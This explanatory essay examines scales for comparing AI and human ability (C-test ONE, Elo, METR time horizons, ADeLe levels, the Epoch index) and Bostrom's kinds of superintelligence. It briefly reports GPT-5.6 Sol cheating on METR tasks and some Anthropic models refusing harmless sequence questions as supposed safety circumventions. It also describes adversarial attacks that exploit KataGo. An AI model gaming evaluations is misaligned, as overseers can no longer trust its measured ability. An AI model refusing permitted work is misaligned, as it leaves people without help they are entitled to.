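In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) built a test called C-test ONE on this idea. Each item is a sequence that the model taking the test has to continue. His original C-test of 1998, designed with Neus Minaya-Collado, measured the length of rules on a very simple imaginary computer. The new version uses a language model as the reference machine. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and a text with probability *q* counts as −log₂ *q* bits long, so an ordinary phrase is shorter than a strange one. The number of steps is the number of tokens that the model generates.

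To find an item's difficulty, the researcher shows the reference machine the start of the sequence and looks for the shortest hint, measured in bits, that lets it continue correctly. The difficulty is the hint's length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of tokens used. This method still depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, but it replaces an imaginary computer with one that has learned from human writing.

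One item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The 13 visible terms include only four tastes. Without a hint, the main reference machine, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-14B, returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it correctly continued with "umami". The hint contributed 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens contributed 10.2, for a total difficulty of 41.8 bits.

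A larger model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented the rules and ran them to produce the sequences. Of 151 items, 107 passed a check that the rule gives the same sequence each time. Next, Hernández-Orallo removed items that had a second plausible answer, which left 71. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with c, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Finally, Qwen3-14B had to continue each remaining sequence using a hint or the full rule, and it certified 51 items. It could certify items that it would never have solved without help, because following a rule is easier than discovering it.

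Twelve language models then took the test, each attempting every item three times. The harder an item was in bits, the less often they solved it, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

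In one of the hardest items, at 303 bits, each term is the name of a snooker ball followed by a number. The number comes from a chain of steps that includes squaring, adding up digits and reversing them. Nearly all the models continued the colours correctly, but none gave a correct answer in 36 attempts.

A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The strongest of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below two thirds correct at 129 bits and below one third at 190, which puts its ability near 160. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 143, and the two weakest models were near 10. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and their abilities on the two measures correlated at 0.87, although the index infers difficulty from the results of many models and this test does not.

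The figures are rough for several reasons. Each difficulty is an upper limit, since a longer search might find a hint that gives a lower figure. Two of the ten hardest items were fairly easy for the strongest models, apparently because Qwen3-14B needed hints that spelled out lists larger models can produce unaided. Some of Anthropic's models refused many of the questions, perhaps because the sequences looked like attempts to get around their safety rules, and other models answered in their place, so the order at the top is uncertain. The time term also made almost no difference, since the hint term alone predicted success about as well.

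### Whether the scale has a true zero

Hernández-Orallo describes his bits as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. That claim needs evidence, because theory guarantees only that changing the reference machine changes a program's length by no more than a fixed number of bits. Adding a constant turns a ratio scale into an interval scale, and this constant could be large.

He checked by measuring difficulty again with two other reference machines, the smaller Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. If all three scales share a zero, each model's ability on one should be a fixed multiple of its ability on another. If the zeros differ, converting between scales will also require adding a constant, as it does between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

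The offsets for the three pairs of machines were +7, +1 and −3 bits, all small enough to be due to chance. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits to describe the same items. This is a change of unit, so it does not change the ratios between models' abilities.

This is better evidence for a common zero than any human intelligence test has produced, but it comes from only twelve models, and two of them are so close to zero on every scale that they help keep the fitted line near the origin. Without those two, the offsets are still compatible with zero, but the uncertainty is larger. The three reference machines are also similar to one another, since all are language models that learned mostly from the same kinds of text, and they measured items from a single battery.

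A shared zero doesn't necessarily mean no intelligence either. An item's hint is zero bits long if the reference machine, a small language model, can continue the item unaided, so the zero point depends on what that model can already do. The items are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, so a brilliant mathematician who can't read English would score close to zero.

Hernández-Orallo did not test any people. Until someone does, the test can't show how many times smarter a machine is than a human, even if its scale is sound.

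### Ten bits or 160,000 bits

Suppose, though, that the scale is sound and a future machine is a thousand times smarter than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that it can search through a thousand times as many possibilities. It would then have about 170 bits of ability, 6 per cent more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 160, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. It could also mean that the machine has a thousand times as many bits, which is 160,000.

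| | Ability | Steps of blind search | Length of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 2^160, or about 10^48 | A sentence of about 100 characters |
| A thousand times the search | 170 bits | 2^170, or about 10^51 | One more short word |
| A thousand times the bits | 160,000 bits | 2^160,000, a number with 48,165 digits | About 17,000 words |

The last column uses Qwen3-14B's typical rate of 1.57 bits per character and ignores running time. At 170 bits, a machine could discover rules about one word longer than those GPT-5.6 Sol can discover. At 160,000 bits, it could work out from a sequence a set of rules the length of a long short story. Both machines could arguably be called a thousand times smarter, although their abilities are very different.

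The same ambiguity affects existing models. GPT-5.6 Sol is about 12 per cent ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash in bits, but the 17-bit gap corresponds to a search about 130,000 times as long. Measured by search length, GPT-5.6 Sol is already further ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash than Son expects ASI to be ahead of humans.

If we switch to the weaker reference machine, all abilities measured in bits grow by a factor of about 1.46, so the ratio between two models stays the same. The ratio between the amounts of search changes, because a gap of 10 bits becomes 14.6 and "a thousand times the search" becomes 25,000 times. So if the check for a common zero holds up, "twice as many bits" is a safer statement than "a thousand times the search".

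No machine could reach 160,000 bits by blind search. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed about 10^120 operations since it began, or roughly 2^400. A blind search that used all of them would reach about 400 bits, two and a half times the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol.

But GPT-5.6 Sol solved items that would take a blind search up to 2^160 steps, using at most 16,000 tokens (about 2^14) for each answer. It could do this because training had made it more likely to generate the right kinds of rule. A thousand times more computing power could therefore add more than 10 bits if developers used it to train a model that guesses better, or fewer than 10 if the model only repeated the guesses it makes now.

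A problem is also easier to search if its parts can be checked separately. A padlock with four wheels of ten digits takes up to 10,000 tries if it opens only when all four are right, but at most 40 if each wheel clicks at the correct digit. Similarly, a rulebook of 160,000 bits might consist of a thousand rules of 160 bits each. If a solver can check each rule separately, finding them all takes a thousand searches of 2^160 steps, or about 2^170 steps in total. The machine with only a thousand times the search could then discover the whole rulebook. If the rules can be checked only all together, the extra search lets that machine find just one more word.

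## Scales now used to compare AI systems with people

Nobody has yet given C-test ONE to people, but researchers compare people with AI systems on other scales. Some are based on who wins games, and others on how long a task takes a skilled person or how many people can do it. An index of benchmark results ranks AI models only against each other.

### Elo ratings

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. It works for any contest with a winner, including games of deception. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If A and B are the two players' ratings, the first player's expected score per game is

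*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Dividing the first player's expected score by the second player's gives the first player's odds, 10^((A − B)/400). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, 800 points means 100 to 1, and 1,200 points means 1,000 to 1.

Adding 500 to everyone's Elo rating changes no prediction, so the scale has no true zero, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. But Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that Elo ratings are logarithms of another number, the Bradley–Terry strength, which does form a ratio scale. Zero strength means losing to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, so "a thousand times better" has an exact meaning in chess.

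Human chess players already differ by that much. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest, has been rated around 2,840 in recent years, 1,200 points above a club player rated 1,640. In this sense, he is a thousand times better than an ordinary club player.

The best chess program, Stockfish, has a rating of roughly 3,650 on lists that rate chess programs. That is about 800 points above Carlsen's rating, which suggests odds of about 100 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. But programs earn their ratings against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people, and the two groups now play very few serious games against each other. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs, but it would raise the calculated odds against Carlsen to more than 300 to 1.

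Perfect play limits how high ratings can go. Chess is almost certainly a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and the best programs make so few mistakes that organizers start their matches from unbalanced positions to reduce the number of draws. Suppose Stockfish drew one game in a hundred against a perfect player and lost the rest. The perfect player would score 99.5 points to Stockfish's 0.5, which gives odds of 199 to 1 and a rating lead of about 920 points. No machine, however intelligent, could then be a thousand times better than Stockfish at chess.

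Lewis also doubts that the odds capture what people mean by being good at chess. Programs find moves no person would, but they beat people mainly because a player has to make a clear mistake to lose, and programs hardly ever make one. If a program never lost or drew against a person, its odds would be infinite, but few people would call it infinitely better at chess.

Elo ratings also rest on the assumption that a player who beats stronger players must be strong, which does not always hold in Go. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the best Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs beat it easily. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect in time. Kellin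 Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

The attacking program's 97 per cent score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's. But the program loses to amateurs, who normally lose to KataGo, so it should also be rated far below KataGo. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because the program would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the program.

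KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own: repeated training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games against the three defended programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A rating therefore predicts results only against opponents like those a player has already met.

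Outside games, winning odds are a poor guide to how much better someone is. Lewis gives the example of a model that outscores another in 99.9 per cent of coding contests. Its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at coding. A programmer who always finishes one minute ahead of a colleague wins every race between them, but an employer might barely notice the difference.

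### Time horizons

METR, a research organization in Berkeley, measures the abilities of AI models in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people typically take to complete the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, but no prior knowledge of the particular project. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

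*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^α).

*P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and α indicates how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses values from METR's data file, lists a 50 per cent horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. These two figures put α at about 0.8, and the same curve implies 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person at most three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they would require many more very short tasks and would be more sensitive to faulty tasks.

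By then the test was nearly too easy for the models. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks in June, so its estimated time horizon depended on how those attempts were scored. METR (2026) put it at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

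*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a new version of METR's time-horizon test, published on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the time horizon, which is the length of task models can complete, measured by how long a person takes, doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

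Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

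### A thousandfold rise in the time horizon

A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, or three years at 3.6 months per doubling. A horizon of one 40-hour week would grow to about 41,000 hours, or roughly twenty years of full-time work. A model with that horizon would have an even chance of completing a technical project that would take one skilled person twenty years.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long it takes the model, so this extraordinary machine would not necessarily work a thousand times faster than today's models. A model also could not reach such a horizon by solving thousands of small problems one after another. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

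On METR's curve, a thousandfold longer horizon multiplies a model's odds of success on any one task by 1,000^α, where a higher α means a steeper curve. That is a factor of about 250 for Claude Mythos Preview (α = 0.8) but only about 60 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 (α ≈ 0.6), so success doesn't become a thousand times likelier for either model.

The unit is also doubtful at such lengths. METR cannot pay someone to work for twenty years to find out how long a task takes, and some tasks may have no human time at all. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. He also mentions that METR's own testers had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, presumably because many of them failed or gave up on longer tasks. By that standard, a model with a horizon of one 40-hour week is about 27 times ahead of a professional.

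Time has a true zero, so the ratio of two horizons is meaningful, but Lewis argues that it isn't a ratio of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had a horizon of 12 hours. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined.

Lewis suspects that horizons grow exponentially because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder. Steady improvement by the models would then look explosive when measured in human hours. On METR's earlier set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to solving about another 6 per cent of the tasks. Ten doublings would multiply the horizon by about a thousand but add only about 60 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. Lewis accepts that the data fit either description, and working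 time may still be the more useful one for an employer.

Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for the models either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming METR's simple curve. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

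The horizon also depends on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam infers that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Part of the gap could come from his method, since he estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index. But METR itself warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work.

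### Levels based on the share of people who succeed

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the human population as the yardstick. Its scales, called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), cover 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. A language model applies the researchers' rubric for each kind and gives the question a level from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

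A question about someone's false belief might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in arithmetic. Comparing these demands with a system's abilities helps predict failures. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, it will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to tie these levels to the world population. If a proportion *p* of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

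*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a hundred thousand at level 5. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so at level 9.9 only one of them succeeds.

A question a thousand times more selective is at level 12.9, where one person in 8.2 trillion, the best from a thousand planets as populous as ours, would succeed. Even testing all of the roughly 117 billion people ever born would reach only level 11.1, so no human data could show which questions belong at level 12.9.

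A person a thousand times rarer than the smartest human might be only modestly smarter. If intelligence followed a bell curve that far out, one person in 8.2 billion would have an IQ of about 195, and one in 8.2 trillion would have an IQ of about 210. That 15-point gap is the same as the gap between an average person and the smartest person in a group of six.

Romero and colleagues call their levels ratio scales in Stevens's sense. The formula partly supports this, because a question that everyone can answer is at level 0 and changing the base only multiplies every level by a constant, as changing the unit does on any ratio scale. They argue that basing a unit on people is no more circular than measuring the length of other objects in units of the average human foot.

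But they use two versions of the formula, and the second adds half a level to every question. Under the second, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0.5, and level 0 would require 316 per cent of people to succeed. The extra half also changes the ratios between levels. A question that one person in a hundred can answer has twice the level of a question that one in ten can answer under the first formula (2 against 1), but only 1.67 times the level under the second (2.5 against 1.5).

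The ratios also depend on which group of people is used. Suppose that among engineers, half can answer the easier of these two questions and a tenth can answer the harder one. Their levels are then 0.3 and 1, so the harder question now has 3.3 times the level of the easier one, even though the questions haven't changed. With lengths measured in feet, by contrast, switching to a larger foot doesn't change the ratio between two lengths.

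A level also does not represent the same step for every ability. Zhou and colleagues assumed a base of about 10 for all of them, but Romero and colleagues estimated very different bases when they compared the levels with human results.

| Ability | Estimated base | Level at which one living person succeeds | Extra levels for "a thousand times rarer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a large volume of material | 32 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
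| Attention | 17 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Original assumption for all abilities | 10 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| Comprehension | About 1 | Never | No number |

A base of about 1 means that people found questions at higher levels of comprehension hardly harder than those at lower levels. For understanding other minds, people even seemed to do better at higher levels, probably because there were too few questions. Recalibrating each scale with its own base could give them all a common unit, if the estimates are accurate.

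That is uncertain, because Romero and colleagues did not test a sample of the world's population. They took results from school tests and other existing studies, and asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. To check this method, they had the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. The predictions were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average on a set of reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 on an international test of school mathematics and science. An error of three points hardly matters for a question that half of all people can answer, but it can change the level from 2 to 1.4 for a question that one person in a hundred can answer.

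The scale is therefore a ratio scale for how rare success is in one fixed population, which is different from how hard the question is. Correct answers could also be rare for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as when a question asks for the name of someone's childhood dog.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single test question:

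score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α indicates how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available results, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they took.

As in the Rasch model, only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so the zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the Celsius scale was originally set by the freezing and boiling points of water. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score was 2.7 before Epoch AI changed its convention.

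According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index in November 2026. The index ranks models against one another, so a top score doesn't show how a model compares with a person. Hong also tried both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

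People also use the index to judge how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's finding that the ECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. This comparison assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of capability, though it doesn't require a true zero.

Lewis doubts that it does, because the spacing between models depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes. If α is 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Other curves would fit the results about as well but space the models differently. He concedes that a different curve would change the details more than the overall trend. He is more concerned that researchers design new benchmarks to separate the latest models.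 If the new benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress can look like a speed-up. Epoch AI's method corrects for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same basic curve.

### What "a thousand times" means on each scale

Winning odds, working time and rarity each support a genuine multiple, though none of them is a multiple of intelligence.

| Scale | Zero | Unit | "A thousand times" |
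|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | Arbitrary | 400 points for each tenfold increase in odds | No meaning for the rating itself |
| Winning odds (Bradley–Terry strength) | Loses to everyone | The strength of a chosen player | Odds of 1,000 to 1, or a lead of 1,200 Elo points |
| METR time horizon | No working time | An hour of skilled human work | From a task of one week to one of twenty years |
| ADeLe level with Romero and colleagues' formula | Everyone succeeds | Each level divides the share who succeed by the base | A thousand times rarer is three more levels at base 10; a thousand times the best human's level is level 9,900 |
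| Epoch Capabilities Index | Arbitrary | One twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | No meaning |

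## What could be a thousand times greater: speed, numbers or quality

Winning odds and working time describe a machine's results. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence that could produce such results. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. A thousand times the speed or a thousand times as many minds is easy to define, but a thousand times the quality is harder.

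### Speed

At a thousand times human speed, a year of thought takes 8.8 hours. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's own illustration, a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, it watches the cup fall for what Bostrom calls several hours. (A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

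Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same factor of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. The fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. If a computer needs 1,000 consecutive switching steps to do the work of one firing, then at a billion steps a second it does the work of a million firings a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 steps a generous allowance. But that allowance covers only sending a neuron's signal, not computing whether to send it. They acknowledge that nobody agrees on how many transistors that computation takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

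Ege Erdil had already objected to comparisons of this kind in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A graphics chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but a language model's basic operation is multiplying two large tables of numbers, which takes around 100 microseconds when done efficiently. A typical model performs about 200 of these multiplications in sequence for each token, so each token takes 20 milliseconds and the model can produce at most 50 a second. A chip engineer replied that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times faster than the brain. But he estimated that a model with 175 billion connections would need some 310,000 times as much silicon as one leading AI chip, and Erdil answered that signals would take too long to cross such an area.

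VentureBeat (2026) reports that in May the chipmaker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. That is roughly 700 words a second, or about 300 times as fast as people talk. It was also 23 times as fast as the median provider of the same model, so a model can become much faster without becoming any better.

Models of the present kind will be difficult to speed up further. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory and then exchange results, and they can't start the next token until they have finished the last. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated that near-future hardware could pass 2,000 tokens a second, but that reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms. The writer Gwern is right that no law of nature limits thought to human speed,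 and Yudkowsky and Soares were mainly estimating what physics allows. But no machine yet thinks 10,000 times faster than a person across the whole range of what people do.

### Waiting for the rest of the world

Even a mind that did so would often have to wait. If a share *w* of a job consists of waiting for outside events, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

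1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

| Share of the job spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.00 | 2 |

Suppose a ten-year project spends 5 per cent of its time, or six months, waiting for cells to grow and parts to arrive. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the other nine and a half years to three and a half days. The project would still take just over six months, about a twentieth of the original time, and even instant thinking would save only another three and a half days. *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading guide, notes that Kevin Kelly, who also made the objection from many dimensions, argues similarly that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought.

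The calculation assumes that the waiting time stays the same. A fast thinker could shorten it by spending a subjective year choosing the most informative experiment, or by running twenty experiments at once instead of one after another. If that halved the wait to three months, the project would go about 40 times faster. Some waits are much harder to shorten, such as the wait to see whether a treatment still works after ten years.

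### Numbers

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines computer copies of human brains, including a "kilo-em" that runs at 1,000 times human speed. He expects hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed, so one kilo-em would cost about as much to run as a thousand copies at normal speed. The kilo-em is usually the better buy because it can do a thousand separate jobs one after another in the time the copies would take to do them in parallel, and it can also speed up a job whose steps must be done in order, which adding copies can't do.

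A thousand copies are nearly as good as a thousandfold increase in speed when the job splits easily into parts. In 2026 a team of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published a proof on paper in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only if someone spells out every step, and mathematicians expected that to take years. According to Anthropic, dozens of copies of its model Claude did it in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and used about six billion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would have needed almost four years, or 71 days at Cerebras's speed.

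The first attempts failed because the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. If every worker has to keep up with all the others, ten workers form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. The agents succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. It keeps a shared map of all the theorems and how they depend on each other. It also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so one agent can build on a theorem while another is still proving it. Anthropic's researchers then tried a smaller project with three ordinary subscriptions, and in three days the agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

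Few jobs can be divided as well as these, because the agents had a published proof to follow and Lean could immediately check whether each piece was correct. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said we learned nothing about mathematics from the result. He meant that the agents had carried out known ideas and found no new ones, but he still called the result an extraordinary achievement.

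Other tasks suffer when several agents share them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Mistakes also spread more easily when nobody checked the agents' work before combining it. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so the experiment measured the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computing among agents and did not test whether adding agents with their own computing would help.

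Extra copies also help when each has a small chance of success. If one attempt solves a problem one time in a thousand, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. If one attempt succeeds one time in a million, a thousand attempts raise the chance to only 0.1 per cent. That thousandfold increase corresponds to the ten bits that a thousandfold search adds. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognize the right answer. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the thousandth attempt may add very little.

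A reader of *Superintelligence 5* doubted that numbers help much even among people. He wrote that there may be 1,000 to 10,000 times as many trained composers today as in the Vienna of Mozart's time, but we don't have a thousand Mozarts. He estimated that the number of scientists grew by a similar factor between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances stayed the same. He blamed poor organization, since scientists can read only a tiny part of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that a discovery like general relativity can be made only once. His count may also be misleading, because people who list the great advances of an age tend to pick about as many for each age. A thousand times as many scientists have probably made far more discoveries, but it would be hard to argue that they have made a thousand times as many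 of equal importance.

### Quality

Quality is the only one of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence without an obvious unit. *Superintelligence 5* compares it with baking, where one baker can be faster than another, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. We can count cakes and minutes, but it is hard to imagine a cake a thousand times better.

Quality can't be converted into speed at a fixed rate, because how much time a better method saves depends on the task. Suppose a clerk adds up all the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 at one addition a second. This takes eleven and a half days, and a clerk a thousand times faster takes 17 minutes. A third clerk, no faster than the first, notices that the numbers form 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, and finishes in under a minute. Her method saves more time than a thousandfold speed-up here, but it would save almost none for the numbers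 from 1 to 10, and for the numbers up to a trillion it would match a far larger speed-up.

Speed can sometimes make up for quality. In the discussion of his essay, Erdil recalled that in 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, while programs on ordinary computers had ratings of only 2,400 to 2,500, roughly 300 to 400 points below his. Given far more time per move, those programs would have played as well as Deep Blue, because they could have looked further ahead, which usually leads to better moves.

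In principle, a patient person with pencil and paper could carry out any computer program, including all the arithmetic that Kimi K2.6 does. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which means about 64 billion additions and multiplications. At ten seconds each, one token would take 20,000 years. A person a thousand times faster would need 20 years, and a thousand such people, dividing the arithmetic perfectly, would need about a week. They could eventually write an excellent answer in a language that none of them spoke. So speed and numbers can replace quality if someone already has the method, but even a millionfold increase in the two combined may be much too small.

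Having more time or more individuals does not guarantee finding the method. Chimpanzees have had millions of years and a great many individuals, and they have not discovered algebra. Bostrom expects that each of the three kinds of mind could eventually build the others, so he says they have the same "indirect reach", although they differ in "direct reach", the tasks they can do themselves. A fast mind could spend a thousand subjective years designing a better one, provided it already had enough quality to do the design work. People seem close to that level, since they have built machines that surpass them at many tasks.

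### Saturation

Increasing speed, numbers or quality helps only if the task leaves room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a ten-year-old can learn to play without mistakes. A superintelligence that played a thousand games against a child who had learned this would draw every game. The game is saturated, meaning that more intelligence no longer improves the result.

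In noughts and crosses, extra intelligence keeps helping for longer against a weaker player than against a perfect one. If the first player starts in the centre, four of the eight possible replies are safe. If she starts in a corner, only the centre is safe, and she can force a win after any other reply. Both openings lead to a draw against perfect play, but a player who understands beginners will choose the corner.

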